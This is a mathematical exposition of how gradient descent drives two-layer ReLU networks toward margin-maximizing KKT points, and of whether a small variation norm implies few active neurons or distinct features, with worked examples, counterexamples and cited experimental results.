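# Margin maximization, the variation norm and the number of active neurons in two-layer networks

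## Two-layer networks, margins and what counts as few neurons

A two-layer neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into a single number by adding up the outputs of many simple units, its neurons. It is the smallest network with a hidden layer, and theorists like it because they can prove things about it that nobody can yet prove about larger models. A network with a thousand neurons can fit a handful of data points in infinitely many ways, but gradient descent, the standard training method, ends at one of them. Mathematicians know that in some settings this fit has the largest margin or the smallest norm. They also know that fits of this kind exist with few neurons, however wide the network is. These results suggest, but may not justify, the conclusion that the features inside a trained network are discrete and separable.

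### The network and its many fits

The formula is

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + … + v_m σ(w_m·x), with σ(z) = max(0, z).

Each term is a neuron with a vector of input weights w_j and a single output weight v_j, and m is the width of the network. The function σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Most networks also add a constant b, the bias, inside σ. The formula covers that case too, because appending a 1 to every input turns the bias into one more input weight.

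With a single real input x, a neuron computes v·σ(wx + b), which is zero on one side of the point x = −b/w and a sloping line on the other. The corner at that point is the neuron's kink. With more inputs, the kink is a line, a plane or a hyperplane. The neuron's activation pattern is the set of training examples on the positive side of the kink.

For n distinct data points with any labels, n neurons are enough. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof. For each choice of input weights, a neuron's outputs on the n points form a list of n numbers. Because σ is not a polynomial, these lists span the whole n-dimensional space, so some n of them form a basis. Solving n linear equations then gives output weights that fit every label. An earlier paper, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking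 generalization* (2016), describes a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters that can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. In its experiments, standard deep architectures also fitted training sets with random labels. Their accuracy on new data was no better than chance, so a perfect fit to the training data does not by itself guarantee accuracy on new data.

Extra neurons make the fit ambiguous. Take the three points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The single neuron σ(x) passes through them. So does σ(x) + c·T(x) for every number c, where

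T(x) = σ(x − 1) − 2σ(x − 1.5) + σ(x − 2)

is a tent: zero up to x = 1, rising to 0.5 at x = 1.5, and zero again from x = 2 onwards. All these functions agree on the data, and at x = 1.5 they disagree by as much as one likes. Nothing in the training error favours c = 0 over c = 1,000. If training reliably lands near c = 0, the reason must lie in the training method, and theorists call such a tendency, with no penalty in the loss to produce it, an implicit bias.

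### Loss, gradient flow and margin

Most of the theory concerns classification into two classes, with labels y = +1 or −1 and the sign of f(x) as the network's prediction, so y·f(x) is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The usual loss is the logistic loss, the average of log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))) over the training examples, which Vardi (2022) takes as the standard case in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. An example's loss is 0.69 when y·f(x) = 0 and about 0.007 when y·f(x) = 5, and it is never exactly zero.

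Gradient descent starts from random parameters θ (all the weights, strung together into one vector) and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest: θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which θ moves along a smooth path with velocity −∇L(θ). Proofs are often easier for the flow, and many of the theorems below hold only for it. (The ReLU has a corner at zero, where it has no derivative; the theorems use a generalized gradient there.)

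The ReLU activation σ satisfies σ(cz) = cσ(z) for positive c. Multiplying every weight in a two-layer ReLU network by c therefore multiplies the output by c², with one factor from the input weights and one from the output weights. A network whose output scales like c^L is homogeneous of order L, so here L = 2. Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022) point out in *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* that this rescaling changes neither the classification nor the places where the function bends.

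Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling it up lowers the loss further, so no finite θ attains the minimum. The weights must therefore grow without bound, and only their direction can converge.

The margin of a network is the smallest value of y·f(x) over the training set, which is its score on the worst-classified example. Scaling up the weights can increase the margin, so a fair comparison uses the normalized margin, which Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, define as the margin divided by ‖θ‖^L. Doubling all the weights of a two-layer network quadruples the margin but does not change the normalized margin.

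### The linear case

The model for the whole subject is a result about something simpler than a network, a linear classifier f(x) = w·x. Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some w classifies every example correctly. There are usually many such directions. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss, from any starting point and with a small enough fixed step size, behaves as

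w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y·(ŵ·x) ≥ 1 on every example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set and grows no faster than log log t in the exceptional ones. Asking for the shortest vector with margin at least 1 is the same as asking for the direction with the largest margin per unit of length. So the length of w grows without limit while its direction tends to the classifier of largest margin, even though neither the length nor the margin appears anywhere in the loss.

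The mechanism is the exponential tail of the loss. An example contributes to the gradient in proportion to roughly exp(−y·(w·x)) when w is long, so the examples with the smallest scores dominate. Soudry and colleagues use four points: (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) with label +1, and their negatives with label −1. The direction (1, 0) classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 0.5. If w = (10, 0), the first point scores 5 and the second 15, so the first contributes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much to the gradient. Its contribution moves w along (0.5, 1.5), which raises the second coordinate three times as fast as the first and turns w towards the diagonal. On the diagonal both points score the same, and the margin per unit length is √2, or about 1.41, the largest possible.

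For these four points alone, the flow has an explicit solution. With the pure exponential loss, the sum of exp(−y·(w·x)), and both weights starting at zero, each weight equals ½ log(1 + 8t) at time t and the loss is 4/(1 + 8t). Each weight grows from about 4.5 at t = 1,000 to about 7.9 at t = 1,000,000, while the loss falls by a factor of about a thousand.

In general, the loss falls like 1/t, but for almost every data set the error in the direction is only guaranteed to fall like 1/log t. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 image set, a case their theorem does not cover, and saw much the same pattern. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, the norm of the last layer doubled from 13.6 to 27.5, and the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The held-out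 loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because larger weights scale up the network's outputs, which increases the loss on the images it still misclassifies.

According to *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026), gradient descent with a very large step size of 1/ε can reach a loss of ε in a number of steps that is a power of log(1/ε), where the power depends on the margin and the rank of the data. At the 1/t rate, this would take about 1/ε steps. However, a fast drop in the loss does not necessarily mean a fast approach to the largest margin.

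The theorem depends on the algorithm as well as the loss. In experiments by Soudry and colleagues, momentum did not change the limiting direction, but Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, led to a different one. If the classifier's bias b is implemented by appending a 1 to each input, gradient descent minimizes ‖w‖² + b², whereas the textbook maximum-margin classifier minimizes ‖w‖² alone.

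### Four ways to count neurons

A linear classifier has no neurons to count. For networks, "few neurons" can mean at least four things, and they come apart easily.

An active neuron is one whose contribution to the function is not zero. Counting active neurons is the most literal reading, and also the most fragile, because many neurons can do the work of one. Here are 1,000 neurons that compute the tent T from above:

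- 250 neurons, each 0.04·σ(0.1x − 0.1), add up to σ(x − 1).
- 500 neurons, each −0.04·σ(0.1x − 0.15), add up to −2σ(x − 1.5).
- 250 neurons, each 0.04·σ(0.1x − 0.2), add up to σ(x − 2).

All thousand neurons are active, but their input weights point in only three directions, so three neurons can compute exactly the same function. Because σ(cz) = cσ(z) for c > 0, neurons whose input weights are positive multiples of one another combine into a single neuron, whose output weight is the sum of their rescaled output weights.

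Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, call the number of distinct directions the effective width. They trained a network of 1,000 neurons on nine data points, using stochastic gradient descent with weight decay (an explicit penalty on the squared size of the weights). They then set aside the neurons that had shrunk to almost nothing and sorted the rest by direction. These formed a few tight clusters, the widest about 0.045 degrees across. Because neurons in the same cluster can still differ by hundredths of a degree, in practice the count needs a tolerance within which directions are treated as the same.

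Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, measure the sparsity of a function of one variable by its kinks, which depend only on the function, because many different sets of weights can represent the same function. The number of kinks can be smaller than the number of directions because kinks can cancel. For example, σ(x) − σ(−x) uses two active neurons but equals x, which is a straight line. With two or more inputs, some functions that look simple cannot be represented exactly. Liang and colleagues note that no two-layer ReLU network of finite width computes max(0, u, v) exactly, although the function has only three flat pieces.

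The last measure is the number of nonzero parameters. *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2025) shows two networks that fit the same two-dimensional data, one with 5 nonzero input weights and biases and the other with 16. A neuron that depends on one input coordinate is much easier to describe than one that depends on a thousand, though each counts as one neuron.

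| Network | Active neurons | Distinct directions | Kinks | Nonzero parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent from 1,000 neurons | 1,000 | 3 | 3 | 3,000 |
| Tent from 3 neurons | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| σ(x) − σ(−x) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

### The chain of claims

The argument from gradient descent to tidy features has four links.

1. Training tends to a large margin. Lyu and Li carried part of the linear result over to homogeneous networks. Once the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases, and the limiting directions are KKT points of the margin problem, which satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum without having to be one.
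2. A large margin means a small variation norm. This norm is, roughly, the least total output weight that suffices to build a function from neurons of unit input weight. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved that for infinitely wide networks the flow ends at the largest margin this norm allows, provided that it converges and that some further conditions hold.
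3. A small variation norm means few neurons.
4. Few neurons mean discrete, separable features, a feature being a property of the input that the network represents and uses.

The tent already shows a limit of the third link, since a small norm cannot by itself guarantee few active neurons. Bubeck and colleagues measure the total weight of a network by adding up |v|·√(‖w‖² + b²) over its neurons. The sum is about 7.26 whether the tent is built from 1,000 neurons or three, because splitting a neuron into smaller copies of itself doesn't change the sum. At best, a small norm can limit the number of directions, or ensure that some network with few neurons computes the same function.

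The fourth link is weaker still, partly because of how the word "feature" is used. Liang and colleagues use it for the directions along which the neurons line up. In that sense, having few directions means having few features by definition. But counting neurons cannot show whether a direction corresponds to a property of the input that one could name, or could change without affecting the others.

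## Where gradient descent ends up: stationary points of the margin problem

For a linear classifier, gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin. The known result for networks is weaker. The direction of the weights still converges, but the limit is only guaranteed to satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest margin. These conditions already limit how many distinct directions the neurons can have, but they do not ensure a large margin, and on some very simple data sets gradient flow converges to a solution with a poor one.

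### Why the margin never falls

Lyu and Li make three main assumptions. The network is homogeneous of some order L. The loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic and cross-entropy losses do. And at some time t₀ the loss is already so low that the network must be classifying every training example correctly. Take the exponential loss

ℒ = exp(−q₁) + … + exp(−q_n),

where q_i = y_i f(x_i) is the score of example i. (The curly ℒ keeps the loss apart from the order L.) Here the threshold is 1, because if the sum is below 1 then so is each term, and every score is positive. For the logistic loss, again summed over the examples, the threshold is log 2. Lyu and Li assume nothing about the width of the network, its starting weights or the distribution of the data. They also don't show that training ever reaches t₀, so some other argument has to cover the early phase.

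The normalized margin can dip for short periods, so the proof follows a smoothed version of it:

γ̃ = log(1/ℒ) / ‖θ‖^L.

The numerator is a soft minimum of the scores. If two examples score 3 and 5, then ℒ is about 0.0565 and log(1/ℒ) is about 2.87, slightly less than the true minimum of 3. The gap is at most log n, so it vanishes when divided by the growing ‖θ‖^L, and the smoothed and true normalized margins have the same limit.

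We give the central step almost in full. We write ρ for ‖θ‖ and split the velocity of θ into an outward part of size a, which lengthens the weight vector, and a sideways part of size b, which turns it.

- Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed, a² + b².
- The length ρ grows at rate a, so log ρ grows at rate a/ρ.
- Homogeneity gives θ·∇q_i = L·q_i (differentiate q_i(cθ) = c^L q_i(θ) at c = 1). Therefore ρa = L·Σ q_i exp(−q_i). Every score is at least log(1/ℒ), so ρa ≥ L·ℒ·log(1/ℒ).

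The rate of growth of log log(1/ℒ) is (a² + b²) / (ℒ log(1/ℒ)). By the third fact, this is at least L(a² + b²)/(ρa), which equals La/ρ + Lb²/(ρa). Subtracting La/ρ, the growth rate of log ρ^L, leaves

d/dt log γ̃ ≥ L·b²/(ρa) ≥ 0.

So the smoothed margin never decreases after t₀, and it strictly increases whenever the direction of the weights is turning.

The smoothed margin is bounded above, so its total rise is finite, while log ρ goes to infinity. By the same inequality, there must be many moments at which the direction hardly turns as log ρ grows. At those moments the gradient points almost straight along θ, and Lyu and Li show that θ, suitably rescaled, nearly satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the margin problem. Taking the limit, they show that every limit point of θ/‖θ‖ is the direction of an exact KKT point.

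For ReLU networks, this theorem covers only gradient flow. Lyu and Li also treat gradient descent with finite steps, but they assume that the network is twice differentiable in its weights, which ReLU networks are not because the ReLU has a corner at zero.

### Why the direction settles

A result about limit points does not guarantee that the direction converges. Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function, based on the Mexican hat surface, on which the flow circles endlessly. In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) ruled this out for ordinary homogeneous networks.

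They assume that the network is definable in an o-minimal structure, a technical condition that excludes endless oscillation. Functions built from polynomials, exponentials, maxima and similar operations satisfy it, including networks with ReLU and max-pooling layers. Let ζ be the length of the path that the direction θ/‖θ‖ has traced so far, and let δ be the final value of γ̃ minus its current value. For definable networks there is an increasing function Ψ, with Ψ(0) = 0, such that after some time ζ grows at most a constant times as fast as Ψ(δ) falls. Since Ψ(δ) cannot fall below zero, the remaining path has finite length, so the direction converges.

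The normalized score of every training example therefore converges, not just the smallest one. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Ji and Telgarsky saw the scores level off in a version of the AlexNet image classifier without biases, which their theorem covers. They also saw this in DenseNet, which the theorem does not cover because DenseNet has biases and skip connections.

### The KKT conditions of a two-layer network

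The margin problem asks for the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for all i.

We can scale any network that classifies all the data correctly so that its smallest score is 1. For a two-layer ReLU network, the normalized margin is then 1/‖θ‖², so minimizing the norm maximizes the normalized margin.

For f(x) = Σ v_j σ(w_j·x), a KKT point is a set of weights that meets the constraints and has multipliers λ_i ≥ 0, one per example, with λ_i = 0 unless example i scores exactly 1, such that

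w_j = v_j · Σ_i λ_i y_i σ′(w_j·x_i) x_i,

v_j = Σ_i λ_i y_i σ(w_j·x_i).

The slope σ′ is 1 when its argument is positive and 0 when it is negative. At zero, σ′ may take any value between 0 and 1.

The first consequence is that |v_j| = ‖w_j‖ for every neuron. Taking the dot product of the first equation with w_j gives ‖w_j‖² on the left. Since σ′(z)·z = σ(z), the right-hand side becomes v_j·Σ λ_i y_i σ(w_j·x_i), which equals v_j² by the second equation. Training dynamics also explain this balance, because gradient flow keeps ‖w_j‖² − v_j² constant for each neuron, a fact that *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) uses in its proofs. If the difference is 5 at the start, it is still 5 when both squares are in the thousands, where it is small relative to either one.

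The data set that Vardi and colleagues use for their main counterexample shows the conditions at work. It has two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1, and a network of two neurons. Here are two of its KKT points, rounded to two decimals:

| | One neuron serves both points | One neuron per point |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron: w₁ and v₁ | (0, 2) and 2 | (0.96, 0.24) and 0.98 |
| Second neuron: w₂ and v₂ | (0, 0) and 0 | (−0.96, 0.24) and 0.98 |
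| λ₁ and λ₂ | 2 and 2 | 0.97 and 0.97 |
| ‖θ‖² | 8 | 3.88 |
| Normalized margin | 0.125 | 0.258 |

Both score exactly 1 on both points. The second has about twice the margin of the first.

### One direction per activation pattern

Suppose for the moment that no neuron has a kink passing exactly through a training input. Then σ′ is 1 on the examples where neuron j is active and 0 elsewhere, and for any neuron with v_j ≠ 0 the first KKT equation becomes

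w_j / v_j = Σ λ_i y_i x_i, summed over the examples on which neuron j is active.

The right-hand side depends on the neuron only through its activation pattern. Two neurons with the same pattern therefore have the same w/v, so their input weights lie on the same line through the origin. They cannot point in opposite directions, because then one would be active exactly where the other is inactive. All neurons with a given pattern therefore have the same direction, and merging them into one neuron does not change the function.

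In the left-hand column of the table, the working neuron is active on both points, and 2·(1, ¼) + 2·(−1, ¼) = (0, 1), which equals w₁/v₁. In the right-hand column, each neuron is active on one point, and its weights are a multiple of that point.

Nothing in this argument limits the number of neurons. Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem*, show that a KKT point remains a KKT point when one neuron is replaced by k copies, the i-th with both its input and output weights multiplied by c_i ≥ 0, where c₁² + … + c_k² = 1. The function and the norm stay the same. For example, one neuron can become four with all weights halved. Under a smooth loss, gradient flow started from the split weights follows the split version of the original path. A network of a thousand neurons can therefore converge to a KKT point at which all of them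 are active and point in the same direction.

When w_j·x_i is exactly zero, the ReLU's slope can be any value between 0 and 1, and each neuron may have its own. Two neurons that are positive on the same examples can therefore have different directions. But the argument still works if the pattern records whether w_j·x_i is positive, zero or negative for each example. If w_j·x_i = 0 on some examples, then w_j is orthogonal to those inputs, and w_j/v_j differs from the sum over the positive examples only by a linear combination of those inputs. So w_j/v_j is the orthogonal projection of that sum onto the subspace orthogonal to those inputs. This projection is unique, so there is one direction per three-state pattern.

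Liang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for regression with noisy stochastic gradient descent and weight decay, in very wide networks as the noise goes to zero. Each learned direction has its own three-state pattern, and there are at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a linear boundary can split the training inputs.

### How many patterns there are

A bound on directions is only as useful as the count of patterns behind it. For n inputs in general position in d dimensions (counting the appended 1 if there are biases), and leaving exact zeros aside, a classical formula gives

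2·[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

activation patterns, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For 100 inputs this is 200 patterns when d = 2, 9,902 when d = 3, and about 3.8 trillion when d = 10. Once d reaches 100, every subset of the inputs is the pattern of some neuron, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

The true limit is lower because examples with λ_i = 0 drop out of the sum, so only patterns over the remaining examples matter. If 12 of the 100 examples have positive multipliers and d = 10, the count falls from 3.8 trillion to 4,072. That is still far more than 12, and far more than the 100 neurons that are always enough to fit 100 points. The KKT conditions therefore put a finite limit on the number of directions, whatever the width, but in high dimension that limit can be very large.

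The situation is much better with a single real input. Safran and colleagues consider labels given by the sign of a network with r neurons, so the labels change sign at most r times along the line. Once the average training loss falls below 1/n, gradient flow converges in direction to a network with at most 32r + 67 linear regions. For r = 3 the bound is 163 regions, regardless of the size of the training set or the width of the network. The constants are loose. The proof uses only the KKT conditions, so it would still work if the limit had a poor margin.

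### How slowly the limit arrives

All of this describes the limit of infinite training time. Lyu and Li also proved how fast the loss and the weights approach it. Up to constant factors,

ℒ behaves like 1 / (t·(log t)^(2 − 2/L)) and ‖θ‖ behaves like (log t)^(1/L).

For a two-layer network (L = 2), ‖θ‖² grows like log t. A network with normalized margin γ has a loss of roughly exp(−γ‖θ‖²), so if the loss falls roughly like 1/t, ‖θ‖² must be roughly (log t)/γ.

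This matters for counting active neurons. Suppose a neuron stops growing while others continue. In the limit its share of ‖θ‖² is zero, so it counts as inactive. At any finite time it still computes exactly what it did before, and its share shrinks only because the others grow. The share falls like 1/log t, so it halves between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000 but does not fall by a further factor of ten until t = 10⁶⁰. Counting active neurons in a real network therefore requires a threshold, and the count can depend heavily on that threshold.

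In these formulas t is the total of all the step sizes taken, so larger steps can shorten the wait. Lyu and Li tested this on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, with four-layer convolutional networks. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the normalized margin reached about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs. (For the margin they divided by the product of the layers' norms.) They then tried a learning rate inversely proportional to the current loss, multiplied by a factor that they adjusted after each epoch. With the loss-based rate the margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³ in the same number of epochs, nearly seven times as much. For the network without biases beyond the first layer, the run went as follows:

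| Epochs | Training loss | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.50 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.30 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 1.18 × 10⁻³ | 99.1% |

With a constant learning rate, 10,000 epochs achieved little more than the first 107 epochs of the accelerated run. Even in the accelerated run, the margin more than doubled between epochs 935 and 10,000, so the direction of the weights was still changing at losses far smaller than anyone reaches in practice. A network trained in the usual way stops far short of the point the theorem describes.

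The larger margin also did not improve test accuracy, which fell by 0.2 points while the margin grew twentyfold. But it did help the networks trained for longer withstand larger deliberate distortions of both training and test images. The gain from the last 9,000 epochs was small for some sizes of distortion.

### When the limit is not even a local optimum

For a linear classifier, every KKT point of the margin problem is optimal because the problem is convex. The problem is not convex for a ReLU network, and Vardi and colleagues showed how far the limit of gradient descent can then fall short of the largest margin.

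If, on the two-point data set, the first neuron starts out active on both points with a positive output weight and the second starts out inactive on both, only the first neuron learns. A small change to the second neuron's weights changes no output, so its gradient is zero and its weights stay fixed. The first neuron must therefore classify both points. If its weight vector tilts towards one point, the other has the lower score and contributes more to the gradient, which turns the vector back. Its horizontal weight therefore stays bounded while its vertical weight grows without bound. After rescaling, the limit is the solution in the left-hand column of the table, with w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2 and the second neuron's weights equal to zero.

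This point isn't a local optimum. For a small ε > 0, change the weights to

w₁ = (ε/2, 2 − 2ε), v₁ = 2, w₂ = (−√(2ε), 0), v₂ = √(2ε).

With ε = 0.1, the first neuron gives (1, ¼) a score of 1 and (−1, ¼) a score of 0.8, and the second neuron supplies the missing 0.2. Both constraints hold, and ‖θ‖² drops from 8 to about 7.64. Shrinking ε brings the solution as close to the original as we like, and its norm is always smaller than the original's. Gradient flow cannot reach any of these solutions because they need the second neuron, which is switched off.

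If the weights start as independent Gaussians of equal variance, the flow gets stuck in this way about 0.6% of the time. Each neuron has about a 7.8% chance of being active on both points and the same chance of being active on neither, and the 0.6% also accounts for the sign of the output weight and for either neuron taking either role. The problem persists if the two points move slightly. The loss of margin can also be arbitrarily large. If the second coordinate is 0.01 instead of ¼, the stuck solution has ‖θ‖² = 200, while a solution with one neuron per point has ‖θ‖² of only about 4.

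However, this trap depends on the network being narrow. A random neuron has an 84% chance of starting active on exactly one of the two points, so a network of a hundred neurons would almost certainly have some that could help. For infinitely wide networks, Chizat and Bach's theorem gives the global optimum under further conditions.

This can also happen without dead neurons. Vardi and colleagues give a second example with inputs (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), all labelled +1, and four neurons, each initially pointing in the direction of a different input. The flow preserves these directions, and the limit has w_j = x_j and v_j = 1, with ‖θ‖² = 8. Each neuron is active on one input and has two others exactly on its kink. Changing the weight vector (0, 1) to (0.1, 0.9), and the other three similarly, keeps all the scores at 1 and lowers ‖θ‖² to 7.28. This initialization is much more special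 than the one in the first example because it requires exact symmetry.

A KKT point reached in the limit is locally optimal if no neuron there receives an input of exactly zero from any training example. The same condition simplified the one-direction-per-pattern argument. Under this condition, small changes to the weights leave every activation pattern unchanged. With the patterns fixed, the problem becomes minimizing Σ‖u_j‖ under linear constraints, where u_j = v_j w_j. This problem is convex, so the KKT point is optimal among all networks with the same patterns, and these include all nearby networks.

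The optimum may not be global. If both neurons in the two-point example start on the vertical axis, pointing up, with positive output weights, they stay there by symmetry. No neuron receives a zero input, so the condition holds, but ‖θ‖² is still 8 instead of 3.88. Vardi and colleagues also found convolutional two-layer networks, and certain sparsely connected networks with three or more layers, that satisfy the condition but converge to points that are not even local optima. In fully connected linear networks, gradient flow reaches the global optimum at any depth.

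A KKT point comes with enough information to test whether it is a global optimum. Multiplying the equation for v_j by v_j and adding over all neurons shows that ½‖θ‖² equals the sum of the λ_i. Now suppose that

|Σ_i λ_i y_i σ(u·x_i)| ≤ 1 for every vector u of length 1.

Any other network that scores at least 1 on every example, with weights v′_j and w′_j, then satisfies

Σ λ_i ≤ Σ λ_i y_i f′(x_i) ≤ Σ |v′_j|·‖w′_j‖ ≤ ½‖θ′‖²,

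so no such network has a smaller norm. In the two-point example, take u in the direction of (1, ¼). At the stuck solution the left-hand side of the test is about 2.06, and the point fails. At the better solution it is exactly 1, which is the maximum over all u, and the point passes. *The Convex Geometry of Backpropagation* (2021) uses this condition, known as dual feasibility, to match KKT points of the network's problem with those of a convex margin problem.

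Ji and Telgarsky give another condition for a nearly optimal margin at finite width, for squared ReLU neurons with fixed output signs. If at some time every direction has a neuron of each sign within ε of it, and every neuron is within ε of its own final direction, then the final margin is within 4ε of the best possible at any width (for inputs of length at most 1). For ε = 0.1, covering all directions takes about 32 neurons of each sign with two-dimensional inputs and billions with ten-dimensional inputs.

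The counterexamples show that training can get stuck at a solution without the largest margin, but the limit on the number of directions still applies there because it holds at every KKT point. In the two-point example, the stuck solution has one active neuron, while the solution with the largest margin has two. A small number of active neurons in a trained network is therefore no evidence that training has maximized the margin.

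### Networks that are not homogeneous

Most networks in use are not exactly homogeneous. An output bias alone breaks homogeneity. In f(x) = Σ v_j σ(w_j·x) + c, doubling all the parameters quadruples the sum but only doubles c. Ji and Telgarsky left the non-homogeneous case open, and *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) solved it for a broad class of networks.

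Exact homogeneity of order M means that θ·∇f − M·f = 0. Cai and colleagues allow this difference to be non-zero as long as it grows more slowly than ‖θ‖^M, and they place similar limits on the size of f and its gradient. In the example with the output bias, M = 2 and the difference is −c, which grows no faster than ‖θ‖. They also require a lower starting loss than before, and the threshold becomes stricter as the permitted difference grows. Under these conditions, a corrected version of the smoothed margin increases, the direction converges, and the loss and the norm change at the same rates as in the homogeneous case.

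Cai and colleagues prove that the limiting direction is a KKT point of the margin problem for a simplified network, f_H(θ; x), provided that f_H has a continuous gradient. This network is the limit of f(rθ; x)/r^M as r goes to infinity. For the network with an output bias, f_H is the same network without the bias. For a two-layer network with GELU activations, a smooth relative of the ReLU, f_H is the ordinary two-layer ReLU network, whose gradient is not continuous. The theorem therefore shows that the direction converges for these GELU networks, but not that the limit satisfies the KKT conditions, so the one-direction-per-pattern argument does not follow. The KKT result does apply to networks with squared ReLUs.

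For twice-differentiable networks, the results extend from gradient flow to gradient descent with any fixed step size, provided the loss first becomes small enough for that step size. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) and *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) find that some other training methods also lead to KKT points, but of margin problems that measure the size of the weights differently.

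The near-homogeneous class includes networks with biases in every layer, residual connections and SwiGLU activations. It also includes the image classifier VGG, as well as ResNet and DenseNet without batch normalization. It excludes normalization layers and softmax, whose outputs stay bounded however large their inputs become. It therefore excludes the standard transformer, which uses softmax attention.

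## The variation norm and how it differs from a kernel norm

The margin problem penalizes the squares of the weights. In a two-layer ReLU network, a squared penalty on both layers acts as a penalty on absolute values, which produces zeros and so favours networks with few active neurons. Squared penalties do not normally have this effect. In linear regression, for example, they shrink every coefficient but rarely make one exactly zero.

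### From squares to absolute values

The neuron v·σ(w·x) computes the same function if w is multiplied by a positive number c and v is divided by c. Take a neuron with ‖w‖ = 4 and v = 1. Its share of the penalty, ½(‖w‖² + v²), is 8.5. Halving w and doubling v leaves the function alone and lowers the penalty to 4. No other rescaling does better, because

½(‖w‖² + v²) = |v|·‖w‖ + ½(‖w‖ − |v|)².

Rescaling does not change the product |v|·‖w‖, and the last term is zero exactly when ‖w‖ = |v|. Every KKT point satisfies this balance.

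For a network with given neurons, the minimum value of ½‖θ‖² is therefore the sum of |v_j|·‖w_j‖. If every input-weight vector has length 1, this is the sum of the |v_j|, which is the ℓ1 norm of the output weights. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, used this argument to show that weight decay on both layers is equivalent to an ℓ1 penalty on the output weights, with input weights of length at most 1. In the two-point example of the last section, the stuck solution has an ℓ1 norm of 4 and the better one has 1.94, each half the solution's value of ‖θ‖².

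The type of penalty affects how many neurons the network uses. Suppose two neurons respond to an input with 1 and 0.9, and the network has to output 1. Output weights of about 0.55 and 0.50 give the smallest sum of squares, so a squared penalty uses both neurons. The absolute values of these weights add up to 1.05. Using only the first neuron, with a weight of 1, lowers that sum to 1, so an absolute-value penalty gives the second neuron a weight of zero.

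The rescaling argument works only if both layers are trained. If the input weights are fixed, a squared penalty on the output weights stays a squared penalty, which gives the kernel norm described below.

### A network with every possible neuron

The ℓ1 penalty on output weights is older than its connection with weight decay. Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues, in *Convex Neural Networks* (2006), imagined a network whose hidden layer contains every possible neuron, so that only the output weights are learned. The output is linear in these weights, so with a convex loss and an ℓ1 penalty, training is a convex problem in infinitely many variables, and every local minimum is global.

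They used neurons with sign or tanh activations, not ReLUs, and proposed building the network one neuron at a time. At each step, the algorithm finds the neuron whose outputs correlate best with the direction in which the predictions should move, adds it, and refits all the output weights. It stops when no neuron's correlation exceeds the size of the penalty, at which point the solution is globally optimal. The inequality over all unit vectors u in the last section is the same kind of optimality test.

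Although the problem is convex in this very large space, the search makes it hard to solve. For sign neurons, the search means finding the linear classifier with the smallest weighted error. This is NP-hard in general, but with two inputs and n examples it takes about n³ steps.

Bengio and colleagues also considered training that adjusts a neuron's input weights. In the network of all possible neurons, this adjustment moves output weight from one neuron to another. We can therefore view ordinary training of a wide network as making many such moves at once.

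Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, worked out the theory for ReLUs and related activations. The natural object is a signed measure μ on the unit sphere, which assigns positive or negative output weight to sets of directions. An ordinary network places lumps of weight on finitely many directions, while a general measure can also spread weight continuously. The function it represents is

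f(x) = ∫ σ(u·x) dμ(u), over all u with ‖u‖ = 1.

The total mass of μ is the sum of all its weight, with negative weight counted as positive. The variation norm, or F1 norm, of f is the smallest total mass among the measures that represent f.

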